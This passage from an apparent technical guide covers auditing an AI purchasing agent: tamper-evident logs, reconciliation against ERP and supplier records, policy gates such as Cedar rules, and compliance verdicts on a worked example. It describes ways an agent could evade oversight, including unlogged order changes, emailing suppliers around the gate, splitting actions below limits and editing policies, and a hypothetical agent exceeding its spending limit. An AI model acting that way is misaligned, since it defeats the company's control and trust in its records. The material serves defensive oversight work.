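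The manufacturer has to adjust the test in two ways before using it. The test compares only the operation and its target, so an increase of €9,000 in the log would match one of €19,000 on the same order. The manufacturer has to compare amounts too. It should also use the ERP system's full change history, because comparing the start of the week with its end would miss an increase that someone reversed on Thursday. That history also gives a more independent version of D, since the paper takes both sets from the software that runs the agent.

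The comparison itself has four steps:

1. Export every order change for the week from the ERP system, under all accounts, in case the agent used an unexpected one.
2. Match each change to one log record by the shared identifier. If that is missing, use the order number, quantity and time.
3. List what remains unmatched in either source.
4. Compare the results with the suppliers' acknowledgements and the carrier's messages, allowing time for late replies.

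| Event | Agent's log | ERP change history | Outside record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1 | +€18,000 | +€18,000 | Supplier A's acknowledgement |
| E2 | +€19,000 | +€19,000 | Supplier A's acknowledgement |
| E3 | Re-route to lane L-48 | No order change | Carrier's confirmation with the same booking ID |
| E4 | +€17,000 | +€17,000 | Supplier A's acknowledgement |
| E5 | None | +€26,000 | Supplier B's acknowledgement |

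E5 is the only order change left over. If someone had written €9,000 into the log for E2 before the first anchor, the comparison would have exposed that too, even though every hash would have matched.

Reconciliation cannot find an action that bypasses all of these records. Suppose the agent emails supplier B to ask for 300 extra units without using the ERP system. Neither the order history nor the order tool's log would contain the request. The manufacturer would need a log from its mail gateway to find the request, or would learn of it when supplier B sent an acknowledgement that matched no order.

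### Why a shared account hides who made E5

The ERP system stored E5 under the account "purchasing-agent". If only the agent could use this account, that would be strong evidence that the agent made the change. But suppose the manufacturer had given the login to three buyers so that they could quickly correct the agent's orders. There are then three explanations:

- The agent changed the order by a route that the harness does not log.
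- The harness carried out the change but failed to save the record.
- A buyer entered the change by hand.

The first two explanations would mean that the agent made an increase above R1's limit. The third would not, because R1 restricts the agent, not the buyers. Supplier B's acknowledgement confirms the €26,000 but doesn't show which explanation is correct.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates the same problem with an email example. A signed and hash-chained log contains three messages, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account, which a person may also have used. The paper treats the verdict on the fourth message as undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it.

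For E5, the ERP system may have stored the network address or program that the change came from. The model provider may also hold a copy of the agent's calls. A call that increases supplier B's order by the same quantity would show that the model proposed the change. The absence of such a call would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because the provider's copies may be incomplete. When Dai and colleagues later tested two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of their calls.

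The shared account also makes routine reconciliation harder. If the agent had its own account, any unmatched change under it would be suspicious, but unmatched changes under the shared account include the buyers' ordinary corrections, and someone has to explain each of those before a change such as E5 stands out. Separate accounts are the cheapest of the protections here, and the manufacturer has to set them up before the dispute.

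### Dividing control of the records

Segregation means that nobody who might want to change a record can do so alone. The manufacturer could divide the work like this.

| Who | May | May not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent and harness | Add records to the agent's log | Change or delete records, or write under another system's name |
| Team that runs the agent | Read the log and add a correction as a new record | Administer the log's storage or the ERP system |
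| IT department | Administer the storage and the ERP system | Approve orders or change the agent's settings |
| Internal audit | Read all the records and reconcile them | Add, change or delete any record |

In a small company, the same two people may run the agent and the ERP system. An outside service provider could then manage the log, or the company could send its accountant a copy of each record. If the purchasing agent hands work to another company's freight agent, each company may have its own records. The software that assigns work among the agents is called the orchestration layer, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes its operator responsible for keeping the separate records consistent.

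A technical setup can easily undermine such a division, as the ledger in the Hearsay study shows. In the first runs, the harness and the outside recorder shared a database account. The harness had the login, so it could have added rows under the recorder's name, though none of the five harnesses did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers created separate accounts and confined each run to a closed network whose only exit was the logging proxy. No run made a connection outside the proxy.

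Even then, one person kept full control. The accounts that wrote the ledger could add rows but not change or delete them, while the owner of the database table could switch off this protection or empty the table. A manufacturer checking whether its log is "append-only" should also check who can change that setting.

### Write-once storage and its override

Write-once storage prevents a record from being changed or deleted until a fixed date. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in such storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. The storage preserves the record itself, which the chain alone does not do.

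How well a storage lock protects the log depends on whether anyone can override it. Storage products commonly offer one setting that lets an administrator with special permission lift the lock, and a stricter one that lets nobody shorten the retention period. The manufacturer might begin with the first, because a mistake in the strict setting can leave it paying to store useless data for years. The strict setting is safer for records that may end up in a dispute. If the manufacturer keeps an override, two people from different departments should have to approve each use, and the storage system should automatically notify someone outside both departments when it is used.

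Even with the lock, someone may be able to close the whole storage account or let the subscription lapse. A second copy with another provider protects against both. Someone who destroys the encryption keys leaves the records in place but unreadable, and putting the keys under separate control protects against this.

### Numbered records and attested hardware

Sequence numbers can reveal some omissions within a single log. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing recorders outside the agents at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegations. Each recorder numbers its entries and keeps its signing key in protected hardware. If someone removes entry 5, the gap shows as soon as entry 6 arrives.

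As in a hash chain, the last entry needs separate protection, such as a closing entry every evening with the day's final number. The numbers also don't help if an action never passes a recorder. If a buyer typed E5 into the ERP system, it would bypass the gate and get no number, so there would be no gap in the sequence.

The recorder may be running altered software. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a hardware remedy called a trusted execution environment, which is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Such hardware can give someone elsewhere cryptographic proof that it is running a specific, unmodified program, a process called remote attestation. In *Airlock* (2026), the recorder for an agent's log runs in an attested virtual machine and sends the log to remote storage, so a checker can learn which software wrote the log and whether anyone changed it later.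 The recorder also logs each network connection that leaves the machine, whether or not the agent reported it.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested a way to tie a single record to the state of the machine that produced it:

1. As the machine starts, a security chip stores hashes of the software that loads. In this test it also stored a value standing for the model.
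2. A separate verifier sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the stored hashes together with that number and a hash of the action's recorded outcome.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

In Sokolov's test, the method accepted a correct record and detected a changed model value, a reused signature, and a false outcome attached to a genuine signature. But Sokolov simulated the chip in software and used a simplified verifier and an invented record. The test shows that the steps work together but gives no evidence about the security of real hardware.

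Attestation also cannot settle the most important purchasing questions, such as whether a buyer approved an order, and it shifts trust to the hardware's maker and the verifier. If the manufacturer uses a model on a provider's servers, its own chip can attest to the harness but not to the model. An attested copy of SWE-agent would still omit rejected calls from its record, because the approved version omits them.

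It could help with E5 in one respect. If the login for "purchasing-agent" existed only inside the attested machine, the manufacturer could rule out the three buyers.

### When the log is unavailable

The log's storage will eventually fail or lose its connection while the agent is working. The manufacturer has to decide beforehand whether the agent should then stop, continue and store its records locally, or continue without records.

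For order changes, the safest choice is to stop when the log can't be written. The gate writes the permission to the log, waits for confirmation that the storage has accepted it, and only then releases the call. If the storage does not respond, the order stays unchanged and a buyer can make the change by hand. If the log fails after the release, it will contain a permission without a result, so an investigator will know to check the ERP system.

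Stopping also has drawbacks, since an outage on Wednesday could have left the adhesive waiting for a delayed carrier. The manufacturer might therefore allow small re-routes during an outage and have the harness keep numbered records until the connection returns. Whoever controls the harness can edit these records before they reach the log, so internal audit should reconcile them first. Continuing without any record is a poor choice because it gives anyone who wants to hide an action a reason to disable the log.

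An agent can also disable a log by accident. In one run of the Hearsay study, 4.5 million codes for an empty character in the record crashed both programs that wrote the ledger. The researchers repaired the programs and rebuilt that run's chain from the record on disk, but a chain rebuilt this way is only as reliable as the file it came from.

Auditors who later find a gap in the log should not count it as a violation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends reporting a lost log as a failure of record-keeping, separately from the verdict on the agent. Otherwise an auditor would treat a missing approval record as proof that nobody gave approval. Sardianos and colleagues add that, before the agent starts work, the company should publish a signed statement of what it will record and for how long. Investigators can then tell whether a record has disappeared or never existed.

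### Who watches the log's keeper?

If the IT department administers both the ERP system and the log, it could change E2 in both. Adding another internal administrator only means that the organization must trust that person instead. Sardianos and colleagues conclude that nobody can defeat a dishonest recorder from within a single organization's systems. Records held by other organizations can only make the dishonesty detectable by contradicting the false record.

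The model provider is one such organization. Dai and colleagues retrieved its stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and each was identical to the copy in their ledger. If they had rewritten the ledger, the provider's copies would have revealed the change. They retrieved the copies within a day. The manufacturer should agree with its provider on how long the copies are kept and who may request them. The copies show only what the model proposed, so the manufacturer would still need the suppliers' records to confirm what happened to the orders.

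A paid witness can hold the log's latest hash. According to Help Net Security, Brian Kuan plans to fund halo-record by selling such a service. If the agent's vendor pays the witness, however, the witness has some reason to keep that customer happy. This conflict of interest is a modest risk when the witness only stores two numbers that others can check, but the risk grows if the witness also decides whether a mismatch matters.

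Choosing keepers with different interests is more useful than adding more keepers. The manufacturer and supplier A would rarely want to falsify the same order in the same direction, but a dishonest buyer and a salesperson at supplier B might if they shared the profit from unnecessary orders. Then the acknowledgement would match the ERP entry, and the goods received at the warehouse might match too, so an outside auditor would have to ask why the factory needed the parts.

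Internal audit can also test the people who keep the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* outlines an experiment, not yet run, in which someone plants known violations, deletes some of the records and signs the shortened log again. The auditors must then reach the right verdict for each case, including "undecidable" where the evidence is gone. The manufacturer could try a smaller version by having a manager make a harmless order change under the agent's account, without a log record, and timing how long it takes anyone to report it.

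## How are decision boundaries written and applied before an action?

Comparing the records would reveal E5 only after supplier B had accepted the larger order. A gate can stop a change like that before it takes effect, but the company first has to write its limits in a form that software can evaluate.

### From a spending table to rules

Most companies have a table of spending authority, which lists how much each role may commit without asking someone more senior. The manufacturer's table might include the entry "Purchasing agent: order increases up to €20,000, above that a buyer". An experienced buyer would know how to apply this, but a rule for software must also specify whether the amount includes tax, which exchange rate applies to an order in dollars, and whether the limit covers new orders as well as increases. R1 covers only increases, so the agent could cancel an order for 1,000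 units and place a new one for 2,000 without R1 applying.

Some limits are harder to translate than others, because a gate needs to know more to apply them.

| Kind of boundary | Example | What the gate must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on one action | R1, R3 and R4 | The details of this action and any approval |
| Running total | R2 | Earlier unapproved increases for the same supplier |
| Required order of steps | Ask supplier A for a delivery date before moving an order to supplier B | Whether the earlier step took place |
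| Separation of duties | Nobody approves an increase they asked for | Who asked and who approved |
| Rule that needs judgement | Order no more than the factory reasonably needs | No fixed set of facts |

Nian and colleagues call a rule structural if a machine can check it from recorded fields. Every rule in the table is structural except the one about reasonable need. The manufacturer could replace that one with a measurable limit, such as a cap of 60 days' stock. The limit will sometimes be wrong, for instance before a supplier's planned shutdown, so a buyer must be able to override it.

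Separation of duties is harder to check when an agent does the work. If a buyer tells the agent to raise an order and then approves the agent's request, the records list the agent as requester and the buyer as approver, even though the buyer made both decisions. The rule should therefore compare the approver with whoever instructed the agent.

### R1 in a policy language

A policy language is a small programming language for permission rules. It lets a company read, test and replace its rules without touching the agent. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, is one of the best known. R1 could look like this in Cedar:

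```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing-agent",
  action == Action::"increase_order",
  resource
) when {
  context.increase_cents <= 2000000 ||
  context.buyer_approved
};
```

The first lines state who may do what, and "resource" stands for any order. The condition after "when" holds if the increase is at most €20,000 or (||) a buyer has approved it. The amount is in cents because Cedar's ordinary numbers are whole numbers, and rounding to euros would let an increase of €20,000.40 through.

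Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. It also ignores any policy it can't evaluate, for example because a value is missing. This is safe here because the permission depends on the amount, so Cedar denies a request without one. If the manufacturer had instead written a general permission for order increases and a separate ban on those above €20,000, Cedar would ignore the ban when the amount was missing and allow the increase.

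### R2 and the seven-day total

Let x be the proposed increase and T the sum of the agent's unapproved increases for the same supplier in the previous seven days. The agent may make the increase without approval if x ≤ €20,000 and T + x ≤ €50,000. If the agent made no such increases for supplier A in the week before E1, the gate should have decided as follows.

| Event | x | T | T + x | R1 alone | R1 and R2 |
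| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1 | €18,000 | €0 | €18,000 | Allow | Allow |
| E2 | €19,000 | €18,000 | €37,000 | Allow | Allow |
| E4 | €17,000 | €37,000 | €54,000 | Allow | Escalate |

If E1 and E2 had never happened, the tool call for E4 would have been the same, and the gate should have allowed it. A gate whose only input is the current call must return the same result whether or not E1 and E2 happened, so it cannot apply R2, however the rule is worded. The manufacturer's gate evidently worked this way, since it let E4 through.

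Cedar cannot add up past orders. Another component has to calculate T and supply it along with the call. (Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, can do the sum itself, but someone still has to give it the earlier orders.) The condition in the policy then becomes:

```
(context.increase_cents <= 2000000 &&
 context.recent_unapproved_cents
   + context.increase_cents <= 5000000) ||
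context.buyer_approved
```

The symbol && means that both limits must hold. Adding R2 as a second "permit" policy would be a mistake, because one matching permission is enough in Cedar and E4 would still pass under R1.

Calculating T correctly is harder than writing the rule. If the component calculates T from the agent's own log, it will miss any change the log omits, so the ERP system's change history is a better source. Two calls can also arrive at almost the same moment. If T is €37,000 and the agent proposes two increases of €7,000, each gives €44,000 when checked separately, but together they bring the total to €51,000. The gate should therefore add an amount to T as soon as it allows the call, and subtract it only if the ERP system confirms that the change failed. T also has to cover a rolling period. If it reset to zero every Monday, the agent could commit €50,000 on Sunday and another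 €50,000 the next morning.

For R2, the manufacturer needs a history of amounts that covers seven days and persists across every session and restart. Some gates keep a history, but not necessarily one that helps with this. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a gate that tracks a session and looks for seven multi-step attack patterns. It reports that existing test suites present actions one at a time, so they could not show what the tracking contributed. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes rules about combinations of tools, which could help with a required order of steps.

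### One order change through the gate

Suppose the change in E5 had reached the gate as a tool call from the agent, and the gate was using the new policy, version 13.

1. The gate receives an order number and a new quantity. The call contains no amount in euros.
2. It looks up the supplier, the old quantity and the price in the ERP system and calculates an increase of €26,000.
3. It evaluates version 13 with no approval, and Cedar returns "deny".
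4. It evaluates the policy again as if a buyer had approved. Cedar now returns "allow", so the gate escalates the call to a buyer. If the answer were still "deny", as it would be for an unrefrigerated lane under R4, the gate would block the call.
5. It records the proposed change, the values it looked up, the policy version, a hash of the policy's text and the verdict.
6. If the buyer approves, the gate checks the price and the total again, records the approval and releases the call once.

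The policy version matters for E4. If the record shows "allow" under version 12, an auditor can look up version 12 and find that it had no condition for R2. The gate applied the policy correctly, and the mistake was in the policy. Without the version, the auditor might look at the current policy and conclude that the gate had malfunctioned.

A gate also needs to be the only way to reach the ERP system. If the agent holds the login, it can change an order without going through the gate, so it is safest for the gate to hold the login and the agent to have no access of its own. The company must also check what each tool does. *ToolGuardian* warns that a tool's description may leave out side effects, so it also analyzes the tool's behavior and source code. Without such a check, a policy that covers only "increase_order" would miss a tool called "update delivery note" that also changes the quantity.

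### What tests of gates have measured

Aegis is an open-source gate that intercepts tool calls from 14 agent frameworks. It extracts all the text in a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks and applies the company's own policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports three tests of the gate.

| Test | Result |
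| --- | --- |
| 48 selected attacks | All 48 blocked |
| 500 harmless calls | 6 false alarms (1.2%) |
| 1,000 calls in a row | Median delay of 8.3 milliseconds |

The delay is small compared with the seconds a language model may take to respond. (A chart in the same paper shows a median of 8.1 milliseconds, which makes no practical difference.) However, the test ran on a local installation, and a gate that looks up orders in an ERP system would take longer.

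At a rate of 1.2%, 10,000 harmless calls would produce 120 false alarms, which would take a buyer six hours to handle at three minutes each. The manufacturer's agent takes about five actions a week, so it would have one false alarm roughly every four months. But the 1.2% rate is based on only six false alarms, too few for a precise estimate. All six had the same cause, an "OR" in a legitimate database query that resembled an attack. Another agent's rate of such false alarms could be close to zero or much higher, depending on how often it writes these queries.

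The score of 48 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose the attacks from published techniques, and they acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Nian and colleagues, whose paper shares authors with the Aegis paper, say that independent replication would strengthen the case. More importantly for purchasing, the attacks were attempts such as running malicious database commands or reading password files, whereas an order increase of €26,000 contains no suspicious text. Aegis also limits each agent to 100 calls a minute, but counting calls does not enforce R2.

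Stricter settings catch more attacks but can stop much more legitimate work. *Parallax* (2026) tested a gate on 280 attacks and 50 legitimate calls. The default setting stopped 277 attacks and no legitimate calls. The strictest setting stopped all 280 attacks, but also 36% of the legitimate calls. At that rate, 10,000 legitimate calls would produce 3,600 false alarms, and the people clearing them would probably stop reading them carefully.

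The three attacks that got through were ambiguous actions, such as deleting a temporary file, that the gate's evaluator classified as harmless. Rules that need judgement raise the same difficulty. *AgentTrust* refers ambiguous calls to a language model. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), ordinary code compares each call with a plan made at the start of the task, and a reasoning model examines only the calls the code flags. This takes less computing, but a bad call that fits the plan never reaches the model.

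### AgentSpec and a payments product

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, take a more general approach and let users write the rules themselves. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check and what to do if they all hold. In their language, R1 might look like this:

```
rule @large_increase
trigger IncreaseOrder
check
  increase_above_limit
  !buyer_approved
enforce
  user_inspection
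end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and "user_inspection" pauses the agent until the user decides. The rule is short because a programmer has to write the function "increase_above_limit", including the price lookup, separately. A condition can also refer to the agent's earlier steps in the same run, but Nian and colleagues note that AgentSpec keeps no lasting record. For R2, the function would have to query the ERP system.

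Wang and colleagues tested hand-written AgentSpec rules on three kinds of agents. With a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules kept the car within the law every time. For a coding agent, the paper reports that the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions. In its combined results, however, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The figure exceeds 90% only after excluding two categories in which the agent had not written the faulty code the test asked for. The researchers then judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. Checking the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average.

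AgentSpec is a research tool, while the Coupa payments agent that PYMNTS described is in commercial use. AgentSpec interrupts an action only if a rule's conditions hold. Coupa's arrangement is simpler because it requires approval before any batch of payments goes out. Nobody has to set a threshold, so a small payment can't avoid approval by falling below one. But the average batch held about 171 payments worth $1.4 million in total, and a person who approves that many at once may not examine any of them closely. PYMNTS does not report missed errors or false alarms, so its figures can't be used to compare the agent's accuracy with AgentSpec's.

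### Approval for one exact order

In all of these designs, a person can approve an action that the gate would otherwise stop, so approvals are open to mistakes and abuse. If a buyer approves "the change for supplier B" and the agent then raises the quantity again, the old approval should not cover the new amount.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also applies its argument about missing records to missing details. An approval that leaves out the amount looks the same whether the buyer agreed to €2,600 or €26,000, so the approval has to include the order, the supplier, the old and new quantities, and the price. The gate should set "buyer_approved" to true only if all of these match the call it is about to release.

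Where an approval is recorded also matters. In one of the paper's constructed cases, the agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email to an outside address, and the mail system logs the delivery. The firm's policy requires a permission from a separate authorization server, whose complete log contains no permission for the email. The email therefore broke the policy, even though someone may well have clicked "confirm". The log entry for that click does not count because the agent's own software wrote it.

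An earlier draft of the AIMS specification (Kasselman, 2026) likewise states that an agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorization. The confirmation must lead to a permission from the authorization server, for example through a request on the user's phone. AgentSpec's "user_inspection" would not meet this requirement unless the company connected it to such a server.

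A buyer does not have to approve each order separately. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* accepts a single permission for a batch if the permission lists each item, and warns that constant requests may lead people to approve without thinking. For the manufacturer, one approval could list five order changes and their amounts. Neither a click nor a signed permission shows what the buyer understood, which also matters for legal duties of human oversight.

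### Signed purchase mandates

Payment protocols for agents turn this kind of approval into a signed document that the buyer's agent can show to a seller. Google announced one such protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. In its original design, a shopper who is present signs a "cart mandate" for the exact items and price. A shopper who will be away signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The agent may buy once an offer meets those conditions.

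A cart mandate approves one action, and an intent mandate is a signed decision boundary. The manufacturer could use either form for orders, although AP2 deals with payments and the manufacturer's suppliers send invoices later. A buyer might sign an intent mandate for "up to 300 more units from supplier A at no more than €60 each, by Friday". Supplier A could check the signature before accepting the change and keep the mandate as evidence.

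The signature does not stop the agent from using the mandate twice. Someone has to record how many of the 300 units the agent has already ordered, which is the same problem as with R2. If the mandate allowed any supplier, no single supplier could keep that count, because each would know only about its own orders.

### Facts signed by other parties

A gate can also apply a correct rule to wrong information. For R4, it needs the goods class of the adhesive and the type of lane L-48, and the agent should not be the one to supply them. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that independent sources sign such facts. For E3, the procedure would be:

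1. The agent tells the gate that it wants to move shipment 2207 to lane L-48. The gate returns a random identifier and a list of the facts it needs.
2. The agent asks the quality department's system for the goods class and the carrier's system for the lane type. Each signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The gate checks that it has every answer, that the signatures are valid, that the identifiers match and that nothing has expired.
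4. It evaluates the rule using only the signed facts. If the rule permits the change, the gate carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.

The agent delivers the answers but cannot forge them, because it has none of the signing keys. It also cannot reuse last week's answer for a different shipment, because the identifier would not match.

Signed receipts can also enforce a required order of steps. In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent may prescribe medication to a transferred patient only if the gate holds a receipt showing that the patient's medical records were released. Similarly, the manufacturer could require a receipt for the inquiry to supplier A before letting the agent move an order to supplier B.

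The scheme can fail because a signature proves who stated a fact but doesn't prove that the fact is true. If the carrier's database still lists L-48 as refrigerated after its cooling unit has failed, every signature is valid, the gate allows the re-route and the adhesive spoils. In Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, each fact comes from one source, so one wrong database is enough to cause this kind of failure. For valuable goods, the manufacturer could ask for a recent temperature reading from a separate sensor. Even when the scheme fails, the signed answer shows which party supplied the wrong fact.

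A true fact can also become false between the check and the action. The expiry time shortens this period but does not remove it. And an agent can split a forbidden action into permitted ones, such as two increases of €13,000, with correct signed facts for each. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges both problems. He also considers collecting signatures too much effort for routine operations, so the manufacturer might require them only for temperature-sensitive goods and large orders. The paper supports the scheme with worked examples and a working prototype, not with measurements from a company that uses it.

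### Mistakes in turning prose into code

Someone has to translate the spending table into code, and companies may want to use a language model for this, which Aegis offers as a feature. Wang and colleagues tested the approach with OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time. The rules it wrote caught 87% of the risky programs. In the driving test, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

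The results for the household robot are unclear because the paper describes one figure in two conflicting ways. It reports that the model's rules stopped 95.56% of risky cases, which would be the recall (the share of risky actions that the rules stopped). But it also calls 95.56% the precision (the share of stopped actions that were risky) and gives a recall of 70.96%. If the recall figure is correct, the rules missed about 29% of risky actions.

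The individual errors are more useful than the totals, and a person could make them too. Some rules were too narrow. One limited the car's speed in fog or rain, but only in the fast lane. Others were too broad. One banned all pouring, when the instruction was to avoid pouring that caused damage. In a third case, the code did not check whether the candle the robot was holding was lit. Similar mistakes in R1 would be covering increases in euros but not in dollars, blocking large reductions as well as increases, or failing to check whether an approval had expired. A newer model would probably make fewer of these errors, but no model can determine whether the manufacturer meant R1 to cover new orders.

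The remedy is to agree on test cases before anyone writes the code. The purchasing department can fill in the right-hand column without reading Cedar.

| Proposed change | Expected verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Increase of €20,000.00, no others that week | Allow |
| Increase of €20,000.01 | Escalate |
| Increase of €17,000 after €37,000 in the same seven days | Escalate |
| Increase of €26,000 with an approval for €26,000 | Allow |
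| Increase of €26,000 with an approval for €2,600 | Escalate |
| Increase with no price in the ERP system | Block |
| New order of €26,000 to replace a cancelled one | The company must decide |

Some systems have a model write the rules for each task. According to *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, a gate called Progent can have a model draft its policy from the user's request. The drafted policy can usefully narrow what the agent may do, for example to a single supplier. It should not replace the company's limits, because a request such as "get 2,000 more units by Friday, whatever it takes" could produce a policy that leaves out R1.

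### Who may change a limit

Anyone who can edit the policy can get around it without altering the log. On Thursday, someone could raise R2's limit to €60,000, wait for the gate to allow E4 and then restore the old limit. Each record would be accurate, and E4 would have passed under the limit in force at that moment.

Kasselman's draft requires policies to be versioned and reviewable. The owner of the spending table, such as the finance director, should approve each change to the spending limits, and someone else should install it. Neither person should belong to the team that runs the agent. The agent must have no access to the policy, including indirect access through a tool that can edit files on the gate's server.

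The decision log should record each policy change, with the old and new text, the reason, the approver and the time it takes effect. The gate should load only policies that have a matching approval. A one-day wait before any limit increase takes effect would make it much harder to raise a limit quickly for one order, and a buyer can still approve an urgent order individually. Lowering a limit needs no waiting period, since the manufacturer may have to restrict a faulty agent within minutes.

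Before installing a new version, the company can run it on past actions and list the verdicts that differ. Version 13 would change one verdict from the manufacturer's week, moving E4 from "allow" to "escalate" and leaving E1 to E3 as they were. If it also changed the verdict on E1, there would be a mistake in the code or the limit.

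## How is a finished log compared with the boundaries?

A gate decides on each action before it takes effect, using the facts available at that moment. A check of the finished log comes too late to prevent anything, as Ferrando notes in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on software that monitors agents. But the check can use records that did not exist when the gate decided, such as supplier A's acknowledgement of E4. It can also find actions that never reached the gate, possibly including E5, and mistakes in the gate's policy, such as the missing condition for R2 that let E4 through.

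Some rules can be checked only after the work is over, such as a rule that a supplier must acknowledge every order change. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for rules about agents' actions and leaves rules of this kind to a later check, because a missing acknowledgement may still arrive. If the rule set a deadline of two working days, the manufacturer could decide it when the deadline passed, but that is still long after the gate's decision.

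Refused actions also need different treatment before and after the event. Ferrando separates attempts from completed effects. If the gate refuses an increase, the attempt belongs in the log but adds nothing to the supplier's total under R2. The gate should then judge the next request on its merits, because if it stayed in a state of violation, it would refuse every later request, including valid ones. A check of the whole week must instead keep every completed violation, since the agent can't undo Thursday's breach on Friday.

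Nian and colleagues measure the time from a violation to a verdict, which they call the audit detection latency. If the manufacturer checks its log every night, it will find E4 within hours and may still be able to cancel the extra units. If it checks once a month, the units may already be in the warehouse when it finds E4.

### Verdicts on one action and on a whole period

Checking one action against one rule gives one of three verdicts: the action complies, it violates the rule, or the case is undecidable because the surviving records lack a fact the rule depends on.

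Managers and customers more often want to know about a whole period, such as whether the agent kept to its limits last week. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires four things before anyone reads the records:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed, who writes them, and confirmation that the auditor can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

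The paper adapts this list from the standards for assurance engagements, in which an accountant first asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. "Our purchasing agent stays within its limits" is too vague to check, but "Every order increase that the agent made in the ERP system from Monday to Sunday met R1 and R2 in the current spending table" is specific enough. Agreeing on the wording first also stops the manufacturer from leaving Thursday out of the claim after finding E4.

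A claim that every action met a rule then gets one of these verdicts:

- **Contradicted**, if the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the rule.
- **Supported**, if every recorded action complied and there is evidence that no action is missing.
- **Undecidable** in all other cases. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the matter.

One proven violation disproves the claim that every action stayed within the boundaries. If the records establish the violation, it happened in every version of events that fits those records, so no document found later can make the claim true. Proving that an approval was missing also requires a complete approval log for the relevant time.

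It is harder to show that the agent stayed within its boundaries, because its own log cannot rule out an unrecorded violation. The gate's settings cannot rule one out either, because they show what the gate would have allowed, not what the agent did. Financial auditors have long tested whether every event that should have been recorded was recorded (completeness) separately from whether the recorded events happened (occurrence).

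### Checking E1 to E5

R1 is the simplest rule to check. E1, E2 and E4 added €18,000, €19,000 and €17,000. Each amount was under €20,000, so all three complied with R1 without an approval.

R2 needs a running total. For an increase e made at time t, the total is

T(e) is the sum of all the agent's unapproved increases for the same supplier after t − 168 hours, up to and including t.

The manufacturer can calculate it as follows:

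1. Export the agent's order increases from the ERP system's change history, for the week in question and the seven days before it.
2. Remove any increase that a buyer approved beforehand.
3. Sort the rest by supplier, then by the time at which the ERP system stored them.
4. For each increase, add up its amount and those of the supplier's other increases in the preceding 168 hours.
5. Mark every total above €50,000 as a breach, and attach it to the increase that caused it.

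For supplier A, the total is €18,000 after E1, €37,000 after E2 and €54,000 after E4. E1 and E2 therefore comply with R2, and E4 violates it on Thursday.

R2 applies to "any seven days", but the program only has to test seven-day periods that end with an increase. If any other seven-day period exceeds the limit, the period ending at its last increase includes all of the same increases, so it exceeds the limit too.

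E4 still counts towards later totals, because the manufacturer has committed the money. When E1 drops out the following Monday, the total falls to €36,000, and the agent may add up to €14,000 without approval. If a buyer accepts E4 on Friday, the company can record that, but Thursday's verdict doesn't change, because the agent had no approval when it made the change.

E3 added only €3,200, so it complied with R3. A record that includes the goods class and the lane type, as the full record does, shows that E3 also complied with R4. Without those details, compliance with R4 cannot be determined unless the manufacturer has saved copies of the sources.

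E5 broke R1 if the agent made the change without a buyer's prior approval. The address or program that the ERP system stored with the change may show who made it, as may the model provider's copy of the agent's calls. The approval system's log shows whether a buyer approved the change beforehand, if the log has no gaps.

| Who made the change | Approval log | Verdict on R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent | Complete, with no approval | Violates |
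| The agent | A prior approval for this exact change | Complies |
| The agent | No approval found, but part of the log is missing | Undecidable |
| A buyer | Any | R1 does not apply |
| Unknown | A prior approval for this exact change | No breach in either case |
| Unknown | No approval found | Undecidable |

If the auditor finds a matching approval, it no longer matters for R1 who typed in the change. So it makes sense to check the approval log, which may take minutes, before asking the model provider for its copies.

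The results for individual events lead to these verdicts on the week:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every increase by the agent met R1 | Undecidable | Nobody has established who made E5 or whether a buyer approved it |
| Every increase by the agent met R2 | Contradicted | E4 took supplier A's total to €54,000 |
| Every re-route by the agent met R3 | Undecidable | E3 complied, but there may have been other re-routes |
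| Every re-route by the agent met R4 | Undecidable | The same, and E3's record must show the goods class and lane type |

The carrier's confirmation of E3 shows that this re-route took place, but to support the claim about R3, the manufacturer would need a full list of the week's bookings from the freight platform. Similarly, a buyer's admission of making E5 supports the claim about R1 only if every order change has to pass through the ERP system and the agent's team cannot edit that system's history. E4 already contradicts the broader claim that the agent met all four limits.

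### Which version of the limits applies

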